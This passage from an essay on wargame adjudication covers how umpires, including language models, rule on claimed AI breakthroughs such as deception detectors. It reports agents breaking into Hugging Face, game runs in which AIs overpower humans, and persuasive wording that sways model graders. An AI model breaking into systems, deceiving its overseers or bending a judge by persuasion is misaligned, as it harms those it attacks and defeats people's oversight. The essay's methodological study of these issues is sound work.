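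- staff of the exercise's sponsor, if it is about to decide whether to fund the same technology

These people can still explain how the technology works. An engineer from the company may know better than anyone why a detector fails on a new model, and the umpire can pass that reason to the other advisers without asking the engineer for a probability. The engineer should use only public information. Even a bare probability of 90% could reveal that the company has an unpublished result.

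A stricter rule would leave few advisers. Most people who understand interpretability work for an AI company, receive money from one or compete with one for staff. Researchers who have publicly forecast AGI by 2028, or said it is decades away, also have a reputation to protect. The umpire can manage these softer interests by asking advisers to write down their employer, funding and published forecasts before play, then choosing a panel whose interests don't all favour the same ruling. The organiser should record the same details for the umpire, particularly if the umpire also designed the scenario.

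A missing adviser is often easy to replace. Hemming and colleagues counted as an expert anyone who knew enough to understand the question, and their groups still did well. A notetaker with a technical degree or a researcher from the white cell can join the panel, which is better than keeping an adviser with a direct stake.

### A ruling in ten minutes

The organiser should choose the advisers and the averaging rule before play. When a disputed claim comes in, the umpire can follow these steps, which borrow from the IDEA protocol but are much shorter than the version Hemming and colleagues tested.

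1. **First minute.** The umpire writes the claim in one sentence, including which system it covers, what counts as success and the deadline.
2. **Minutes two and three.** Each adviser privately writes the lowest plausible chance, the highest, a best estimate and one reason. Asking for the two limits first is meant to make people less overconfident.
3. **Minute four.** The umpire reads out the figures without names. If the best estimates are within about 15 percentage points of each other, the umpire takes the median and rolls.
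4. **Minutes five to seven.** The umpire gives the reasons for the highest and lowest figures and asks whether the advisers have understood the claim in the same way. Nobody has to agree with anyone else.
5. **Minute eight.** The advisers write new best estimates, again in private.
6. **Minute nine.** The umpire takes the median. If a scientific dispute remains and a team has a decision that depends on it, the umpire also prepares the two memos.
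7. **Minute ten.** The umpire rolls and records the first figures, the second figures, the reasons and the result.

If an adviser says "impossible" or "certain", the umpire should ask what rules out the alternative. If the adviser cites a fact, such as that the chips don't exist in the scenario, the umpire can refuse the claim. If the adviser has simply never seen it done, which is true of every breakthrough, the adviser should give a probability above zero. If time runs out before advisers give their second estimates, the umpire uses the median of the first ones. If an expert player objects to the result, the umpire can ask for the objection in writing, check at once whether it points to a plain mistake, and otherwise keep it for the debrief.

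## Would another umpire have ruled the same way?

At the end of a ten-minute ruling, the umpire writes down one probability and rolls the dice. Another umpire with different advisers would probably have written down a different one. The difference matters far more when the move is a claim to have solved alignment, and the game can only end well if the claim is true, than when the move is a press conference.

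Suppose the umpire gives the lab's detector a chance *p* of working. Games end well in a share *a* of the runs in which it works and a share *b* of the runs in which it doesn't. Over many runs, the share of good endings is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The players' decisions mostly determine *a* and *b*, the chances of a good ending if the deception detector works and if it fails, but the umpire sets *p*, the chance that it works. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, and the players behave in exactly the same way, an umpire who sets *p* at 10% will see good endings in 18% of runs, and one who sets it at 60% will see them in 58%. An organiser who concluded from the second umpire's runs that "most games end well" would be relying on that umpire's opinion of deception detectors. If *a* were 60% and *b* 50%, the two umpires would see good endings in 51% and 56% of runs, so the ruling would hardly matter.

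News reports rarely separate what the players did from what the umpire decided. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm among many observers" about runaway competition. One observation behind that alarm is that no team delayed its advanced AI over safety. The players made that choice before anyone rolled to see whether the AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good futures almost always require rivals to coordinate, but that conclusion depends partly on the rule that one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending, and partly on how safe the facilitator judged each system to be.

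### What is known about human umpires

No published study seems to have given the same breakthrough claim to several human umpires and compared their rulings. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) looked for studies that compared ways of adjudicating while holding everything else fixed, and found none. He plans a test in which two wargamers rule on 40 moves without seeing earlier rulings, but has not run it yet.

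The best evidence comes from Intelligence Rising's facilitators, who judged the safety of advanced AI systems differently and acknowledge small differences in how they resolved other actions, such as a government's takeover of a company. They also passed lessons to one another, so when the three of them agree about what the game teaches, their views are not independent. Existing facilitators recruited new ones through their professional networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that because the same people designed and ran the game, they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly.

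The game's records cover too few games to reliably show whether a facilitator influenced the outcomes. The three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games, some of them together. Even if two facilitators ruled identically, a gap at least as large as 10 safe endings in 20 games versus 5 in 20 would turn up by chance about one time in five.

Organisers can learn more by comparing the odds umpires set than by comparing outcomes. If one umpire gives the detector a 30% chance of working and another gives it 50%, the same roll of percentage dice will produce the same result 80 times in 100, so the two will seem to agree. But over many games, the detector will work far more often under the second umpire.

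### Language models as umpires

A language model can rule in seconds and, unlike a human umpire, can rule on the same move again without remembering its first answer. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviewed 100 works from 2020 to 2025 on AI in wargames and found few attempts to automate games in which players can propose anything and the umpire can answer with anything. Most breakthrough claims come from such games.

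Several groups have now tried using an AI model as umpire. Snow Globe, a system from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, can play characters in open-ended games, invent events and evaluate outcomes. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's habit of making things up is useful here, because the umpire has to produce outcomes that nobody planned but that still make sense. They call this "hallucination with purpose". It is also a risk when the umpire rules on a claimed breakthrough, because an invented reason why a detector works can read just like a real one.

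Brennan and colleagues also noticed that the choice of model affected play. A small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character should not have, and a larger one did so less. These models were playing characters rather than ruling, but an umpire with the same tendency might make treaties too easy to reach. The part of the trial with human players was a single six-player game, and it did not test whether Snow Globe would give the same ruling twice.

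*Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, a War Room article by US Army War College staff, describes how a few of the college's seminars used AI models during the 2026 academic year in a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Faculty uploaded both teams' plans and asked a model where the plans clashed and what the outcome should be. They deliberately gave it no criteria, so it used its own: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well each plan combined different kinds of forces, and dealings with allies. When the plans led to large-scale combat, the faculty decided who won and the model filled in the losses.

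The instructors corrected details the model made up and sometimes changed outcomes to give students a problem to solve, such as recovering a disabled ship. Groups used different commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so two seminars with the same plan could have received different rulings for reasons unrelated to the plan. In teaching, that inconsistency may be acceptable in exchange for a faster game, and the participating faculty considered the game a success. But it would make the seminars hard for an analyst to compare.

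In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, one model makes every ruling and updates each team's scores, which decide the winner. According to the rules, the game involves no dice or luck, but chance would still affect the result if the model would rule differently on the same move on another day.

Another open-source simulation of the race to AGI has four AI companies, each played by its own model, and panels of three models that check the moves and score the results. Its builders found that older models struggled as judges with the arithmetic needed to enforce limits on money and chips. Claude, GPT and Gemini serve on the panels while also playing their own makers' companies, which invites suspicion of favouritism. The builders have published observations from dozens of short runs, but no measure of how often a panel would repeat its ruling.

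#### The same move, ruled on twice

Epstein measured this by having models rule again on 378 moves from nine games about the aftermath of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In these games, a player states the odds of success, the umpire sets a target and any bonus, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept every move and die roll fixed, so a changed outcome could only come from the umpire.

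In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance. The game's rulebook set a target of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the roll of 10 succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling without the rulebook's figure, set a target of 12 with no bonus, so the same roll failed.

The table shows the share of outcomes that changed when the same model ruled on the same moves a second time.

| How the model ruled | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
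|---|---|---|
| It adjusted a target set by the rulebook | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| It set the target itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed rulings about three percentage points more often than a second run did, and nine games are too few to confirm that gap. The choice between free and semi-rigid adjudication therefore affected repeatability more than the choice of model did. The chance of a changed ruling grows over a whole exercise. If an ending depends on ten independent rulings, each with a 5% chance of coming out differently, the chance that at least one changes is about 40%. At 15% each, it is about 80%.

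The overall success rate doesn't show how often umpires disagree. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight. An organiser who checked only whether the umpire was too generous would have missed most of these differences.

A changed ruling matters more when a conclusion rests on fewer rulings. The published report on the games found that in all nine games, the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents. That finding rests on 190 rulings and held in every model's first run, though one second run lowered the count to eight. The report also found that the next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of the nine games, but this rests on 15 rulings. The panel raised the count to nine, and every model that ruled a second time changed its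 own count. A decisive breakthrough claim is more like the second finding, because the game's ending may rest on one ruling.

Epstein's models also never answered "not sure" in 1,511 rulings, though they had that option, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 56%. An organiser could not have used disagreement within the panel as a warning either, because rulings on which its members disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's.

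A repeatable ruling can still be a bad one. Epstein's rulebook sets the target for a die roll from the player's own stated odds, then adds a bonus of up to 3 to the roll for arguments in favour. If a player claims a 90% chance of success for the deception detector and has three more arguments for it than against, the target is 3 and the bonus is 3, so the attempt fails only on a natural 1. The rulebook gives the same 95% chance every time, but that figure starts from the estimate of a player who wants the detector.

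The study has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein's company sells exercises of this kind. He had no human rulings or correct answers for comparison, so he measured how much the rulings changed, not which were right.

#### Persuasive wording

A breakthrough claim comes with an argument from somebody who wants it to succeed. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models that graded solutions to mathematics problems. Persuasive phrases swayed all of them, often leading them to give wrong solutions higher scores. Asking a model to compare two solutions side by side did not remove the effect.

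Players can also sway the umpire without meaning to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images, and found that an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgements about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion. The organiser's wording can change the ruling too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two instructions with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions, although the researchers ran each one 20 times.

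None of these experiments used claimed technical breakthroughs. The mathematics problems come closest, but they have correct answers, unlike claims about an invented model. Models are probably no harder to sway when there is no correct answer to check against, but nobody has measured this.

An organiser who wants a model to help with rulings can test it in an hour before play. The organiser gives the model the same detector claim twice, once in the flat language of the four questions about what the tool does and how, and once as a confident player would put it. The test can also vary the order and number of arguments, which *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines in models acting as legal decision-makers. If the model's odds move by 20 points, it should see only the flat version during the exercise, and a person should set the odds for anything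 decisive.

Organisers also need to settle who may overrule the model. Yanoschik, who worked on US Army computer simulations, warned in 2011 that participants lose confidence in a simulation when staff override its results without a set procedure explained in advance.

### What the remedies cost

#### Fixing the outcome before play

The organiser can decide in advance that the detector works, or roll for it before the teams arrive. Every group then faces the same fact, so that ruling can't cause differences between groups. The open-source AGI simulation does this with an "alignment breakthrough" event, which no company has to claim. In test runs the companies became more open after it, while partial nationalisation led them to hoard resources, but the builders consider their three-turn games too few for firm conclusions.

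This remedy prevents the lab from affecting the result. Its players should know that, or they will waste moves on research that can't change the outcome. The organiser's beliefs still shape the result, as they do with Dstl's booklet of odds, but others can object to them before play. The remedy suits an exercise about how governments respond to a breakthrough, but in one about whether companies invest enough in safety, it would remove the reason to invest.

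#### Writing down the ruling and what it assumes

A useful record includes the assumption that would reverse the ruling if it were false. An umpire might write, "Round 3. The lab says its detector will work on the next model. Odds 20%; advisers' final figures 5%, 20% and 35%. Rolled 14, granted. Assumes that separately trained models represent lying in much the same way. Low confidence. A refusal would have stopped the release." This takes about two minutes to write and gives an outsider something specific to dispute.

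If a model made the ruling, the record should also include its exact version, settings and full instructions. Epstein didn't record the versions or settings of his own models and says an exact rerun may not be possible. He proposes that organisers publish a short "adjudication statement" that gives these details, how often the umpire rules differently on the same case, and the number of rulings behind each conclusion.

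Somebody should also watch the umpire. Epstein reports that Downes-Martin calls adjudicators dominant players and recommends studying their behaviour as closely as the players'. In practice, this means having one notetaker follow the umpire's table and ask at the end which rulings were close. It helps to agree on this beforehand, partly because an umpire who is running late will find it irritating.

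#### Replaying from the ruling

The most direct check is to go back to the ruling, reverse it and play on. The organiser needs a copy of the situation at that point, including the resources and what each team knew. If the ruling came at the end of the third of six rounds, replaying the last three adds 50% to the playing time. Replaying only the next round takes much less time and includes the decisions that follow most directly from the ruling.

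However, players remember the first version, including which rival was cheating and how it ended. If there are enough players and a second umpire, it is better to split each team in two when the ruling arrives and send the halves to separate rooms, one with a detector and one without.

One replay can't show that the ruling caused every difference between the two games. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) had language models play 598 games of a bluffing game three times each. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but only 62% of the games had the same winner all three times. Human teams may vary less or more, but some of the difference between two rooms will always be chance. The teams' decisions in the first few minutes after the ruling are better evidence of its effect than how the two games ended.

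#### Asking other umpires

Running the scenario again with a different umpire takes as much effort as the first run, and a few repeats provide little evidence. If a third of all umpires would refuse the detector, three chosen at random would still all grant it 30% of the time. An organiser needs 11 umpires who all give the same ruling to be 95% confident that fewer than one in four would rule differently.

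Sending the claim out on paper takes far less time. Each outside umpire gets the claim, the situation and the arguments on both sides, but not the original ruling, and writes down odds and a reason. At 15 minutes each, 11 umpires need less than three hours in total. They should come from outside the designers' circle, because people who learned from the same facilitators will tend to give similar answers. These umpires don't see the room or hear the players, so their odds may differ from the original umpire's for reasons other than judgement.

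During play, a second umpire can write down odds before the first announces any. Epstein notes that the British defence ministry's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* also recommends rotating adjudicators. Rotating them between runs works better than within one, because two umpires in the same run might rule on the same detector using contradictory assumptions.

### What the after-action report can say

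An after-action report is the organiser's account of an exercise and its lessons. If a breakthrough ruling decided the result, the report should give the ruling and its odds next to the result, so that people quote them together. The table continues the example of the detector that the umpire granted at 20%.

| The report can say | The report can't say |
|---|---|
| "After the umpire granted the detector, the regulator stopped its inspections within a round." | "Detectors make regulators complacent." |
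| "The lab had no plan for a detector that failed." | "The lab's safety strategy worked." |
| "In both rooms, with and without a detector, ministers asked for an outside test." | "An outside test would have found any flaw." |
| "The game ended safely after a ruling with a 20% chance." | "Deception can be solved in nine months." |

The third statement on the left is the strongest, because both rooms made the same decision after opposite rulings. But two rooms are only two groups, so the report should describe what they did and leave claims about ministers in general to a longer series of games. The statement about the missing plan is also safe, because it describes preparations the players had made for the lab before the dice roll.

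Report writers are most likely to overreach when two runs end differently. In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a worried US government led a pause and humans won easily. In another, China was the worried power and the AIs won easily. A participant who compared the two argued that China has much less leverage than the United States. That may be true, but in the second run the AI's player had also drawn the AI's goals at random, so we can't tell from the two endings how much of the difference came from China's position and how much from the draw.

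Downes-Martin's other complaint about adjudication is that organisers make players' decisions the main output of a game. Epstein concludes from this that the reasons behind those decisions are more worth keeping. If a minister says she would delay a release unless an outside laboratory had tested the detector, her reason is evidence of what officials look for, however the umpire then rules on the detector. The evidence is weaker if she gave that reason only after learning that the detector had failed, so the notes should record when she gave it.

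If the organisers ran neither a replay nor a check by outside umpires, the report should state that nobody tested the opposite ruling. Readers can then treat the ending as one story that followed from one umpire's judgement. If the game was run many times under each ruling, readers could put in their own odds. A reader who thinks the detector has only a 5% chance of working, in a game where *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, would expect a good ending 14% of the time.
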